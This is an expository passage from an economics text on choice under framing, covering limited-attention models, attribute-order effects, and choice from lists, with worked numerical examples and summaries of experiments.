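Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested several of these models in an online experiment, reported in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* They collected 12,297 choices among lotteries from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, covering every possible menu of the lotteries used. To understand a lottery, participants had to do a small mental task, which had three levels of difficulty. The difficulty changed the presentation but not the lotteries, so it fits Salant and Rubinstein's definition of a frame. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), also describes it as a frame.

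In an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, participants could always take a default that was worse than the lotteries but needed no effort. The researchers assume that participants took it only when they had considered none of the lotteries, which lets them estimate attention separately from preferences. In the *logit attention* model, which Brady and Rehbeck proposed in 2016, every set of options D has a weight η(D). The probability of considering D is its weight divided by the total weight of all subsets of the menu, including the empty set.

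Suppose 1/2 of people take the default when only x is on offer, 1/5 when only y is, and 1/7 when both are. If the empty set has a weight of 1, the weights in the three menus must add up to 2, 5 and 7. So {x} has a weight of 1, {y} has 4, and {x, y} has 7 − 1 − 1 − 4 = 1. If people noticed x and y independently, as in Manzini and Mariotti's rule, only 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 would take the default from the larger menu. In this example the share is 1/7, so x and y compete for attention.

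Aguiar and colleagues let preferences differ between people, and compared the models with the data:

| Data | Random utility | Independent attention | Logit attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High difficulty | Not rejected | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| Medium difficulty | Rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Low difficulty | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |

When they pooled all three levels, they rejected random utility but not logit attention. The attraction effect appeared only at medium difficulty, which helps explain why random utility failed there. They found no sign of choice overload (people taking the default more often from larger menus), which none of the models in the table allows.

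For framing, the more important result is that random utility fits the choices at high and at low difficulty only if preferences differ between the two, even though the lotteries were the same. With logit attention, Aguiar and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same at every level and only attention changed. They estimate that failing to consider every option led up to 24% of people to a worse choice at high difficulty, 17% at medium and 4% at low.

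Practice may account for part of the improvement, because each participant faced all three levels and the task became progressively easier. Logit attention is also harder to reject than independent attention, because it has a separate weight for every subset of the options. And the experiment used a frame that makes options hard to understand, where limited attention is the natural explanation. It is weaker evidence about banners and default options, which leave every option as easy to understand as before.

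## What if choice depends on the order in which attributes are described?

Doctors who read the same symptoms in different orders can reach different diagnoses. Basu Mallik and colleagues cite three papers published between 1995 and 2000 that found this. Since the order doesn't directly favour any diagnosis, it must change how the doctors combine the symptoms.

### Designing a suit or a car

Economists who treat a product as a bundle of attributes often assume that its utility is the sum of the attributes' utilities. The order of the attributes doesn't affect the sum, so a customer who designs her own suit should choose the same suit whether she picks the fabric or the lining first.

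Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, tested this in three field experiments with custom-made suits and cars. Two were natural field experiments, in which customers don't know that they are taking part. Changing the order in which people made decisions about the attributes changed the design of the suits, and both the design and the price of the cars that people bought. The firm suggested a default option for each attribute, and the order mattered because customers were more likely to accept the defaults in some orders than in others.

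*Order in Product Customization Decisions* explains the effect by mental depletion. Choosing among many options is tiring, so customers who start with the attributes that offer the most options have less capacity left for later decisions, even easy ones. Customers who start with easy decisions show little depletion, even when hard decisions come later. A firm can therefore raise revenue by choosing the order and the defaults together. Suppose a carmaker's default sound system costs €600 more than the basic one. If 30% of buyers accept it after an easy decision and 50% accept it after choosing among 50 colours, asking about colours first earns an extra €120 per buyer.

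Since customers were spending real money, these experiments are good evidence that order matters outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about why. Someone who has just compared dozens of fabrics may accept the next default because she is tired, or because she has learned that most of the differences are too small to care about. Customising a product also differs from reading a catalogue, because the customer settles each attribute before she gets to the next, while a catalogue reader makes a single choice at the end.

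### When does an attribute start to count?

Fisher (2023), in *Measuring the Factors Influencing Purchasing Decisions*, examined what happens within single choices. In his first study, 51 people who had fasted for three hours bid for 40 snacks, which showed how much they wanted each one. They then chose between pairs of snacks 200 times, at random prices from one cent to $3. Fisher carried out one randomly selected decision, so participants had a reason to take every decision seriously.

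Participants chose by moving a mouse cursor to the left or right of the screen. Fisher divided each choice into 101 equal slices of time and estimated how much the differences in bids and prices each affected the cursor's direction. He took an attribute's influence to begin at the first slice from which its effect stayed statistically significant until the end. On average, desirability began to influence the cursor's direction at slice 60 and price at slice 82.

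Fisher's second method uses only choices and response times, not cursor data. It uses a *drift diffusion model*, which psychologists often use for quick decisions. A running total moves partly at random and partly towards the option that looks better, and the person chooses when it reaches a barrier on either side. Usually all attributes start to affect the total at the same moment, but Fisher gave each its own starting time.

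Suppose the barriers are at +10 for a tastier snack and −10 for a cheaper one, and the random part of each step has a standard deviation of 1. Taste moves the total up by 0.1 per step and price moves it down by 0.1. If both count from the first step, the person chooses each snack half the time. If taste starts 25 steps earlier, the total averages about +2.5 when price begins to count, and she chooses the tastier snack about 62% of the time. An attribute that starts earlier can therefore influence the choice more than another with the same weight. Fisher estimated average starting times of 1.13 seconds for desirability and 1.38 seconds for price.

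People differed a good deal. When the snack they wanted more was also more expensive, participants took the cheaper one 29% of the time on average. Those for whom price started to count earlier did so more often. Differences in starting times accounted for 63% of the variation between people by the cursor method, and 27% by the second method. But thrifty people may have learned to look at the price first, so thrift could cause the early start as well as result from it. An attribute with little weight will also take longer to show a significant effect on the cursor. Fisher checked for this problem and still found the relationship.

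The screen layout gives better evidence of cause and effect, because Fisher randomised whether both snacks appeared above or below their prices. Participants took the cheaper snack in 27.0% of these conflicts when the snacks were on top, and in 31.8% when the prices were on top. Putting the prices on top also reduced the head start of desirability from 26 slices to 19. The effect on choices is modest, but the change in layout was the same for both options and gave no information about either. A second study, in which 105 people chose between durable goods, also found that desirability started to count before price.

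In a third study, Fisher labelled one product's price as discounted without changing what participants would pay. Price then began to influence the decision earlier, and people chose the cheaper option more often when it had the label. This is less clearly an effect of attribute order, since the label applied to only one product and might suggest that it normally costs more.

### Weights that depend on position

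The order in which attributes are described can reverse a choice. Suppose phone A scores 9 for its battery and 4 for its camera, phone B scores 5 and 7, and a shopper gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever attribute she reads about first and 0.4 to the second. If she picks the phone with the higher weighted total, she chooses A when the battery is described first (7.0 to 5.8) and B when the camera is described first (6.2 to 6.0).

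| | Battery | Camera | Value with battery first | Value with camera first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Phone B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

When the battery is described first, A is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 to the customer, and she buys it. When the camera is described first, she buys B.

Her choice reverses only if each phone is better on one attribute and the effect of position is strong enough for the phones involved. If A were better on both attributes, she would buy it in either order. A is ahead by 4 points on battery and behind by 3 on camera, so describing the camera first makes her switch to B only if the first attribute has a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. With a weight of 0.55, she would buy A in both orders, and an observer who tried only these two phones would conclude that order didn't matter to her.

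Giving more weight to what comes first is a *primacy effect*, and giving more weight to what comes last is a *recency effect*. With a recency effect, such as weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the last two columns of the table would swap, and putting battery first would sell B. Psychologists have found both patterns. Fisher suggests that memory may explain part of the difference, because the experiments that found recency effects generally asked people to remember information, and people remember recent information better. In his own experiments, all the information stayed on the screen.

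A seller can also emphasise an attribute without moving it, for example by printing it in larger type. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, someone's choice from a holiday catalogue may depend on whether the front page shows a casino table. In the weighted rule, emphasising an attribute raises its weight wherever it comes in the list.

### Galperti and Cerigioni's model

In *Listing Specs*, Galperti and Cerigioni (2024) present what they call the first model of choices that depend on the order or emphasis of attributes. They characterise it in terms of observable behaviour, extend it to choice probabilities, and apply it to markets and negotiations, where people may choose the order strategically. The two-phone rule is far simpler, but it still shows why a seller or negotiator would care about the order.

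Suppose the values in the table are in hundreds of dollars, both phones cost the same to make, and the two sellers compete on price. The seller of the less attractive phone cuts his price to cost, and the other seller charges as much above cost as he can without losing the customer. The last column assumes that the shopper's true preferences weight the attributes equally, so A is worth $650 to her and B $600.

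| | She buys | Price above cost | Value to her minus price above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A | $50 | $600 |
| Battery first | A | $120 | $530 |
| Camera first | B | $20 | $580 |

The buyer is worst off when the battery is described first, even though she then buys the phone that suits her better, because that order exaggerates A's advantage and lets A's seller charge more. When the camera is described first, she buys the wrong phone, but the phones seem so similar to her that competition keeps the price down. A's seller would pay a website up to $120 per sale to put the battery first, while B's seller would pay only $20 to put the camera first. If the website sells the choice of order to the highest bidder, it will put the battery first, which is the worst order for her.

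This comparison uses equal weights as the standard, though it isn't obvious that it should. Salant and Siegel define a buyer's true utility by how she values products without any frame. That works for music, which a shop can turn off, but a shop can't describe a phone without putting some attribute first. Fisher showed everything at once, and the layout still affected choices. A planner who wants to help the shopper therefore has no unframed choice to use as a benchmark. In a working paper version of *Listing Specs*, Cerigioni and Galperti (2021) discuss several approaches to welfare instead of relying on one.

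The order of the agenda in a negotiation can affect choice in the same way as the order of a list. Suppose a job candidate gives a weight of 0.6 to whichever attribute is discussed first and 0.4 to the second. She has an outside offer that scores 6 on salary and 6 on leave, so it is worth 6 to her in either order. Each point of salary or leave costs the employer the same. If she weighted the two equally, he would need to offer more than 12 points in total to win her. But if he discusses leave first and offers 8 points of leave and 3.5 of salary, she values the package at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 6.2 and accepts, although it totals only 11.5 points. She would have valued the same package at 5.75 with equal weights, or at 5.3 if she had insisted on discussing salary first, and would have turned it down in either case.

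### Two effects that look like something else

Cerigioni and Galperti also find that attribute framing can make choice depend on the order in which people see the *options*. Suppose each phone's web page starts with its best feature, and the shopper compares all the phones' features in the order used on the first page she opens. She starts with battery and buys A if she opens A's page first, but starts with the camera and buys B if she opens B's page first. An observer would see her buy whichever phone came first and might conclude that she favours the first option on any list. But if both pages started with battery, she would buy A whichever page she opened first.

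In a second working paper version, Galperti and Cerigioni (2021) make another connection to list order. They explain how to embed their model in the standard theory of *rational inattention*, in which people decide how much to learn about their options because learning takes effort.

The other effect resembles the *endowment effect*, in which people demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to anyone who gives the mug and the money equal weight. If an owner thinks about the mug first, keeping it counts for 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and a price of p dollars counts for 0.4p, so she sells only for more than $9. If a buyer thinks about the money first, the mug counts for 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the price counts for 0.6p, so he pays at most $4. No price is acceptable to both, even though they like the mug equally.

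The example assumes that owners and buyers start from different places. Fisher describes query theory, a psychological account in which people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions have more influence. If owners first ask why they should keep the mug, and buyers first ask why they should keep their money, their prices will differ as in the example. But the order is then in the person's head, so an observer can no longer record it as a frame.

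### Does IIA hold within one order?

Under the two-phone rule, choice depends on the order in which attributes are described. Once the order is fixed, each phone has a value that depends only on its own scores, so the rule satisfies Salant and Rubinstein's Salient Consideration condition.

Other ways of using the attributes in sequence violate IIA even when the order is fixed. Suppose the shopper shortlists every phone within 3 points of the best on the first attribute, then chooses the shortlisted phone that is best on the second. Battery comes first, and a phone C is added that scores 7 for battery and 5 for camera. The best battery score is 9, so she keeps A and C, drops B, and chooses C for its better camera. If A sells out, the best battery score falls to 7, so B makes the shortlist and she chooses it because its camera is better than C's. Removing A therefore changes her choice, even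 though she had not chosen A.

A similar failure can occur if people interpret later information in favour of whichever option is ahead after the first attribute. Cerigioni and Galperti cite a 2006 paper by Carlson, Meloy and Russo on this effect, called "leader-driven primacy". Which option is ahead depends on what else is on the menu. If the leading phone sells out, another takes the lead, and the favourable interpretation it then receives may be enough for it to overtake the phone that the shopper would otherwise have bought.

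Whether IIA holds within an order therefore depends on how people process attributes, and an observer can test it by varying the menu while keeping the order fixed. The test needs menus of more than two phones, because both the weighted rule and the shortlist pick A over B when battery comes first. Their choices differ only when a third phone is added or removed.

### Which orders does an observer need to see?

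An observer needs to see a shopper's choices under both orders to separate her taste from the effect of position. If she treats a point of battery as worth three points of camera when battery comes first, she may care a lot about batteries, or she may give a lot of weight to whatever comes first. Suppose that with camera first, she treats a point of battery as worth only 4/3 points of camera. If coming first multiplies the weight of either attribute by the same factor, the observer can calculate both her taste and the effect of position. Apart from position, she weights battery √(3 × 4/3) = 2 times as much as camera, and she gives an attribute √(3 ÷ 4/3) = 1.5 times as much weight when it comes first as when it comes second.

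With three attributes, two orders can still be enough if the observer chooses them well. Each row below shows the relative importance he might find for a point on each attribute.

| Order | Battery | Camera | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, camera, screen | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Camera, screen, battery | 4 | 5 | 3 |

He can measure only the proportions within a row, so he has to put the rows on the same scale. Each row multiplies the same three tastes by the same three position weights, so the product of the three numbers should be the same in both rows, and here it is 60. When battery moves from first to last, its importance falls from 10 to 4, so last place has 0.4 times the weight of first. When camera moves from second to first, its importance rises from 3 to 5, so second place has 0.6 times the weight of first. The position weights are therefore in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, and dividing the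 first row by them gives tastes of 2 : 1 : 1.

He would have learned less by reversing the list, because the camera would stay in the middle and he couldn't tell whether a low figure for it reflected her taste or its position. He needs every attribute to change position, as happens when he moves the first one to the end. He could then use a third order to test his assumption that position affects every attribute in the same way. Without that assumption, he might have to try every possible order: 6 for three attributes and 3,628,800 for ten.

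Individual choices give only inequalities. If the shopper buys A with battery first and B with camera first, and she cares about the two attributes equally, the observer learns that first place has a weight above 4/7, but not how far above. Choice probabilities can give exact figures. Suppose shoppers follow Luce's rule and each phone's Luce weight is e raised to its value in the table. A's share of sales against B is then 77% with battery first and 45% with camera first. Suppose the observer also offers A, with battery first, against a phone that has the same camera but scores one point less for battery. A gets 65% of those sales, which means that a point of battery is worth 0.6. From this and the 77%, the observer can work out that a point of camera is worth 0.4.

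He also needs to control who sees which order, because a website may list first the attribute its customers already care about most. Fisher avoided this problem by showing every participant both layouts, and drew new prices each time so that people could not repeat an earlier choice. If the phones and prices are fixed, it is safer to assign each shopper to one order at random and compare the shares across orders.

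Varying which attributes people see does not test whether the order of the attributes matters. Basu Mallik and colleagues' multiplying rule gives the same result whichever attribute comes first, so it excludes order effects. If an observer recorded shoppers' choices for every possible set of attributes but always listed the attributes in the same order, all the data could fit the rule even if the shoppers would have chosen differently from a rearranged list.

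## What if choice depends on the order in which options are presented?

Unlike the order of the attributes, the order of the options can favour one of them directly, because only one can come first.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study people who choose from a *list*, a sequence of different options from a finite set X. A *choice function from lists* D gives the option chosen from every list. D(a, b), the choice of someone who sees a and then b, may differ from D(b, a). The list need not be written down. For example, job offers arrive one at a time, and a researcher deciding where to submit a paper may think of the journals in a certain order.

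With three options there are 15 lists, counting those with only one or two options, and 46,656 possible choice functions. Rubinstein and Salant narrow these down with an axiom called *partition independence*. If a person cuts a list in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners, she must end up with the option she would have chosen from the whole list. In symbols, if L₁ and L₂ are the two parts,

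D(L₁ followed by L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

Partition independence is equivalent to a version of IIA for lists, under which removing an unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged as long as the others stay in the same order. List IIA implies partition independence for the following reason. Suppose the decision maker chooses a from the whole list, and a is in the second part. By list IIA, she also chooses a from the second part alone, and from the pair of a and the first part's winner. She therefore also ends up with a when she chooses from each part and then between the two winners.

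### Order can only break ties

Rubinstein and Salant prove that a choice function satisfies partition independence exactly when it works as follows. The person ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and each group of tied options has a label, "first" or "last". From any list, she chooses the highest-ranked option or, if several tie, the first or last of them, according to their label. An employer behaves like this if he grades every applicant and, when several share the top grade, always hires the one who applied earliest. With three options, only 20 of the 46,656 possible choice functions satisfy partition independence.

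The proof starts with pairs. For any a and b, the decision maker chooses a in both orders, b in both orders, whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. If she chooses the same option in both orders, it ranks above the other. If her choice depends on the order, they tie.

The ranking must be transitive. Suppose a ranks above b and b above c. From the list (a, b, c) the decision maker takes a, since b beats c and then a beats b. Deleting b, which she did not choose, leaves her choice unchanged, so she also takes a from (a, c). The same argument applied to (c, b, a) shows that she takes a from (c, a). She takes a in either order, so a ranks above c. Similar arguments cover the ties.

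The labels must also be consistent, so she can't choose the first of a and b but the last of b and c.

- From (b, a, c), b beats a and then c beats b, so she takes c. Deleting b shows that she takes c from (a, c).
- If she also took c from (c, a), her choice from (c, a, b) would depend on where she cut the list. Choosing between a and b first leaves (c, a), from which she takes c. Choosing between c and a first leaves (c, b), from which she takes b. So she must take a from (c, a).
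- From (b, c, a), c beats b and then a beats c, so she takes a. Deleting c shows that she takes a from (b, a). But she takes the first of a and b, which is b here, so this is a contradiction.

The result extends to longer lists. If we delete all but one of the options she rejects, then by list IIA she still chooses the same option, whichever one we keep, so nothing on the list ranks above it. Any options that tie with it share its label, so it must be the first or the last of the tied group, depending on their label.

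### Satisficing in both directions

Under Salant and Rubinstein's list rule, a person takes the first option that is good enough, or the last if none is. This is a form of *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955. Suppose an agent lists four flats in the order A, B, C, D, and they are worth 4, 7, 9 and 6 to a tenant. If the tenant accepts any flat worth at least 7, he takes B, but he would take C if the agent reversed the list.

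| Lowest value she accepts | Reading from A to D | Reading from D to A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | D |
| 8 | C | C |
| 10 | D | A |

When she accepts anything worth at least 5, she misses the best flat in both directions. When she insists on at least 8, only C qualifies, so the direction doesn't matter. When she insists on at least 10, nothing qualifies and she ends up with whatever she sees last. Order therefore matters when two or more flats are good enough, or when none is.

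Satisficing fits the theorem. The flats that are good enough all tie and have the label "first", and the others all tie below them and have the label "last".

*The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) considers shops in which some buyers read a shelf from the left and others from the right, and each buys the first acceptable product they see. If two or more products are acceptable to everyone, no arrangement sells the same product to both groups, because the first acceptable product from the left is the last from the right.

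The rule for a list with nothing acceptable assumes that the list ends. Someone scrolling through an endless feed has no last option to fall back on, and if she insists on 10 she may never stop. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) extends choice from lists to infinite sequences, in which the person also has to decide when to stop looking.

### Keeping a current favourite

Partition independence rules out some natural ways of reading a list. One is to stop at the first option that is worse than the one before it, and take the earlier one. If the options are worth 2, 5, 4 and 9 in that order, a person who does this takes the 5 and never sees the 9. If the 4 were not on the list, she would take the 9.

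Another way to choose from a list is to keep a current favourite and give it a slight advantage over each new option. Suppose the employee choosing among pension funds x, y and z, worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, gives the bonus of 1.5 to her current favourite instead of to the default. If she reads them in the order x, y, z, she keeps x over y (2.5 to 2) and then replaces it with z (3 to 2.5). Without x, she starts with y and keeps it over z (3.5 to 3). Removing x, which she didn't choose, changes her choice from z to y.

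*A theory of iterative choice in lists* (Guney, 2014) characterises procedures in which a person goes through a list keeping one option at a time, when an observer can see the order. The first option is the initial "survivor", and at each later position the person decides whether to replace the survivor with the next option. The person chooses the option that survives to the end. The decision can depend on which of the two options is already the survivor, so x may survive when y comes after it, and y may survive when x comes after it.

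Under this procedure, the choice from a list must match the choice between the option that survived the earlier comparisons and the last option. For example, an employee who chooses y from the list (x, y) and y from the list (y, z) must choose y from (x, y, z). Choices from pairs therefore determine all the others. Three options form six ordered pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, including the 20 that satisfy partition independence.

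Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, studies choice from a list when the observer can't see the order. The person has a single mental list of all the options and uses it for every menu. She goes down the list, compares the current winner with the next option on the menu, and keeps the better one. These comparisons may form a cycle. Yildiz motivates the procedure by supposing that the person can remember only one option at a time.

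The pension employee behaves this way if she always thinks of the funds in the order x, y, z. An observer who records only her menus and choices finds that she takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}, and z from all three. No ranking of the funds fits these choices, but the observer can work out that z comes last on her list, because y would have eliminated z if z had come earlier. He can't tell whether x comes before y, since both orders lead to the same choices.

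Yildiz's axiom rules out cycles among inferences of this kind. Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but y from {x, y, z}. No list explains these choices, because an option that wins every pairwise comparison wins from the whole menu on any list. With three options, 12 of the 24 choice functions satisfy the axiom. Six of these maximise a ranking. In the other six, the pairwise choices form a cycle, and the last option on the list wins when all three are available.

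The outcomes of the comparisons can also be random. In Yildiz's example, a listener chooses between two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite, and in any pair she is equally likely to choose either. Under Luce's rule, she would choose each recording a third of the time. But if she compares the first two recordings on her list and then compares the winner with the last, she chooses the last one half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because the last has to win only one comparison and the others have to win two. Debussy's share is therefore a half if it is last on her list and a quarter if a Beethoven recording is last.

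### How far down the list?

People who don't read to the end of a list tend to choose options near the top. Ishii, Kovach and Ulku (2020), in *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists*, suppose that a person sees the first k options, where k is random, and then chooses from those. The choice itself may also be random. The model resembles Salant and Rubinstein's limited-attention model, with the list as the attention ordering and k as the number of options considered.

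Suppose a decision maker likes z best, then y, then x, and she reads only one option 50% of the time, two 30% of the time, and all three 20% of the time.

| List | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| y, x, z | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| z, y, x | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Swapping x and y at the top of the list moves 50 percentage points from x to y and leaves z's share unchanged. In this model, swapping the top two options moves share only between those two, because the swap matters only to people who stop after one option. The observer can therefore infer from the size of the shift how many people do so. Ishii and colleagues show that the probability of every stopping point, and how the person chooses from the options she has seen, can be inferred from choices from lists.

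Under the model, swapping the top two options never changes the share of any other option. Moving an option up the list also never reduces its share, so the model can't explain an advantage for the last option unless some people read from the bottom.

Online, people often mark several items instead of choosing one, for example by liking posts or filling a shopping basket. *Sequential Approval* (Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü, 2018), published as *A model of approval with an application to list design* (2024), models this behaviour as *approval*. A reader has a fixed ranking of the items, but her standard and her patience vary from day to day. She goes down the list, approving each item that meets that day's standard, until she reaches the limit of her patience. This limit can apply to the number of items she reads or the number she approves.

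For example, suppose x always meets her standard, y meets it 80% of the time and z 50% of the time. Her limit is one item on 50% of days, two on 30% and three on 20%, independently of her standard.

| List | What the limit applies to | x | y | z | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | Either | 100% | 40% | 10% | 1.5 |
| z, y, x | Items read | 20% | 40% | 50% | 1.1 |
| z, y, x | Items approved | 45% | 55% | 50% | 1.5 |

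In the first list, y gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, because she must like it and have a limit of at least two. In the last row, x gets 45% from the bottom of the list, because when she rejects y or z she has more of her limit left for x.

If the limit is on how many items a person reads, an item's approval can depend on its position but not on the items around it. The axioms also require that approval rise with each step up the list and that better items gain more from each step. If the limit is on how many items a person approves, an item's approval also depends on the items before it. Swapping two neighbours must then transfer approvals from one to the other without changing the total.

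A platform that wants as many approvals as possible should list the best items first if readers limit their reading, but the order doesn't affect the total if they limit their approvals. To find out which limit applies before choosing an order, the platform can keep one item in place, swap a better item above it with a worse one below it, and check whether the fixed item's approvals change. In the table, y is in the middle of both lists. Its approval rate stays at 40% if readers limit their reading, but rises from 40% to 55% if they limit their approvals.

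People don't always go down a list once from the top. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (Valkanova, 2024) models a person whose attention jumps at random from one item to another and who compares two items at a time. Rearranging the items has no effect if this process is *reversible*, which means that in the long run, for every pair of items a and b, she moves from a to b as often as from b to a. The process is not reversible if, for example, her eyes always travel from a to b to c and back to a. Valkanova shows that if the process is reversible and every pair has some chance of being compared, the person's choices are exactly those that Luce's rule allows.

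### When the order varies and nobody records it

A shopper may reach the same cameras through different websites, each with its own order. An observer who records the menus but not the orders will see her choices vary. Rubinstein and Salant prove that partition independence holds if and only if, however the orders vary, adding an option to the menu never makes her more likely to choose one of the others. In that case, each order breaks her ties in a fixed way and so gives her an ordinary ranking, which means the observer can't distinguish her from a population of people with different tastes.

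A small survey by Rubinstein and Salant suggests that the order of presentation can affect choice. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more article. Seven papers, numbered arbitrarily, had passed review, but there was time to read only three. The 131 respondents chose which papers to read as follows.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
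| Share who would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

About 39% picked the first three papers and 19% picked the first, middle and last. Suppose the fifth paper is the best. Few editors would read it in a list of seven. Adding two worse papers to the end would put it in the middle, so more editors might read and publish it. The survey didn't include a list of nine, so this effect is a conjecture.

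### First place in an email

Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 people. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied these emails from 2013 and 2014, when the average list had about 20 papers. The order depended mainly on when each paper cleared the NBER's checks, and had no significant correlation with signs of quality, such as a highly cited author.

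The paper at the top of the list got 33% more views of its summary page, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than other papers in the same week, though the citation figure covers only papers from 2012 and 2013. The true effects may be larger, because about half of the subscribers had asked for particular topics only and did not always see a paper in the same position as on the full list. The effect on citations is the most surprising, since citing a paper takes far more effort than clicking on it.

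Views and downloads fell somewhat down the list, but the largest effect was the jump for the first paper. Order would not have mattered if readers had looked at every title and opened the papers that seemed worth their time, and interest should have fallen gradually if they had stopped once they found enough good papers or grew tired. Feenberg and colleagues think that readers skim, looking at a few prominent places before something interrupts them. The last paper also got extra views and downloads, though fewer than the first. That contradicts models in which a higher position always helps, unless some readers start at the bottom.

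### Last place in an experiment

In *Working memory and attention in choice* (Rustichini, Domenech et al., 2023), participants saw two options one after the other, then chose between them. Other things being equal, they were significantly less likely to choose the first option. In the paper's model, attention to an option builds up evidence about its value, and this evidence then fades. Suppose both options are worth 10 and the evidence for the first has faded by a fifth when the person chooses. The person then compares 8 with 10, and the first option would have to be worth 12.5 to match the second. As this explanation predicts, the second option's advantage was larger for participants who did worse on working memory tests.

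However, people do not remember all earlier items equally well. *Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* reports a task with sequences of four pictures, in which participants remembered the last picture best, followed by the first. Their accuracy on a memory test was 78% for the first picture, 74% for the second, 67% for the third and 90% for the last.

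Two differences between the email and the experiment can explain why the position chosen most often differs. Subscribers could stop reading at any point, while participants saw both options before choosing. The email also stayed on the screen, so subscribers didn't have to remember the first title while reading the tenth.

Suppose two options are equally good, and a share q of people take the first without looking at the second. The others look at both and choose the second 60% of the time, because their memory of the first has faded. The first option's share is then q + 0.4(1 − q), so it is chosen more often overall whenever q is above 1/6, even though people who look at both tend to choose the second.

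Later options do not always have an advantage, even when people see every option. Rubinstein and Salant describe an experiment by Liu and Simonson in which participants saw two products and kept one, then saw eight more one at a time and decided each time whether to switch. Among those who bought their final choice, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second, compared with the 10% each expected if order made no difference. These participants always had a current favourite, as in Guney's procedure, and may have been reluctant to give it up.

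The effect of order can also depend on which features the options share. In experiments by Houston, Sherman and Baker, which Rubinstein and Salant also cite, people tended to prefer the second of two options when the two shared their bad features and differed in their good ones, and the first when they shared their good features and differed in their bad ones. This would happen if people judged the second option mainly by what it added to the first, so that new good features counted in its favour and new bad ones against it.

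## Which choices would tell these accounts apart?

Suppose a shopper buys a certain camera only when it has a "recommended" banner. The banner may make her value the camera more, or she may not notice the camera without it. An observer with ideal data would see her choice from every menu, with every set of marks such as banners, and in every order of presentation. He could rule out some accounts of her behaviour, but he could not distinguish between accounts that predict the same choices in every case.

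### When marks only add to what she notices

Let B be the set of options that a shopper notices when the shop marks nothing. Suppose that B never changes, and that marking an option only makes her notice it. When the shop marks the options in F, she considers every option in B or F and chooses the one she likes best.

Frame-dependent utility can reproduce these choices exactly. Each option in B gets its true value and a boost of zero. Every other option gets an unmarked value below all of these, and a boost that raises it to its true value when marked. In any frame, the options she would overlook then rank last and the rest have their true values, so the best option in B or F has the highest value.

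The shopper in the earlier three-option example takes b when b is marked and takes a otherwise. Someone who likes b best, then a, then c, but overlooks b when it is unmarked, makes the same choices in all eight frames.

Varying the menu can help. Suppose a sells out, the shop marks nothing, and she takes b over c. Then she notices b even without a mark. She also notices a, since she takes it when it is in stock. So the mark on b can't have moved her from a to b by making her notice b, and it must have changed how she ranks them. This argument assumes that B stays the same when a sells out. A shopper who looks further down the page when her usual camera is missing would make the same choices without any change of taste.

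Cheung and Masatlioglu (2024), in *Disentangling Attention and Utility Channels in Recommendations*, ask how to tell the two channels apart. In an earlier version, a chapter of Cheung's thesis, they prove that choices fit the attention account exactly when they satisfy two conditions. The first, IIFA, requires that unmarking an option the shopper did not choose leaves her choice unchanged. The second, the *sandwich property*, requires that if she makes the same choice when the shop marks a small set of options and a larger set containing them, she also makes it for every set in between. Frame-dependent utility requires only IIFA, so any choices that fit the attention account also fit the utility account. Varying which options are marked can therefore rule out this attention account alone, but never the utility account alone.

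### Marking the option she already buys

The simplest violation of the sandwich property involves three frames. A shopper chooses *a* when the shop marks nothing, *b* when it marks only *b*, and *a* again when it marks both. The attention account can't explain the return to *a*, because she already noticed *a* when nothing was marked, so marking it adds nothing to what she considers. A boost to utility can explain it. If *a* is worth 5, *b* is worth 4 and each mark adds 2, she chooses *b* when only *b* is marked (6 against 5) and *a* when both are marked (7 against 6). With three options, the attention account allows only 15 of the 33 choice rules that satisfy IIFA.

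A similar test works on market shares. In the earlier two-option example, a had 60% of the market when the shop marked nothing, 10% when it marked only b, 70% when it marked only a, and 40% when it marked both. Marking b reduced a's share by 50 points when a was unmarked, but by only 30 when a was marked. Under the attention account, the first loss can't exceed the second. Everyone who buys unmarked a already notices it, so anyone who would leave it for marked b would also do so if a were marked too. Here the first loss is 20 points larger, so at least 20% of these shoppers must value a more when it is marked. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that comparisons of this kind, together with the requirement that no Block–Marschak sum is negative, characterise populations whose members all follow the attention account.

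With Luce weights, neither channel is a special case of the other. In the attention version, each shopper has a usual product and chooses by Luce's rule between it and any marked products. Suppose the usual product is a for 40% of shoppers, b for 40% and c for 20%, and the weights of a, b and c are 3, 1 and 1. If the shop marks c, three-quarters of a's buyers stay but only half of b's, so the shares become 30%, 20% and 50%. In F-Luce, a and b would still have equal shares, because a mark reduces the share of every unmarked option by the same proportion. Uneven losses are a sign of attention, but a weak one, because b would also lose more than a if it were a closer substitute for c.

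### Marks that take attention away

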